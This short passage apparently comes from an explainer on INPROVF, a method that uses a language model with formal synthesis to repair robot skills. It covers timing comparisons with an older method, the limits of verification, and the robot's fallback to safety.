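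In the smallest workspace, INPROVF took 92 seconds on average, compared with 144 seconds for an older method that uses only formal synthesis. In the three larger workspaces, the older method never finished within its 50-minute limit. Meng and colleagues caution that the comparison may be unfair because the language model ran on faster, better-optimised hardware.

A successful check shows that the new skills work in the robot's model of the world, but not that the arm can physically make the movement or that the map is right. If all five rounds fail, the robot should report only that it found no way to continue.

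Ninety-two seconds is also too long to wait on a wet floor or in a fire doorway, so the robot should use its fallback to reach a safe place before looking for a repair.
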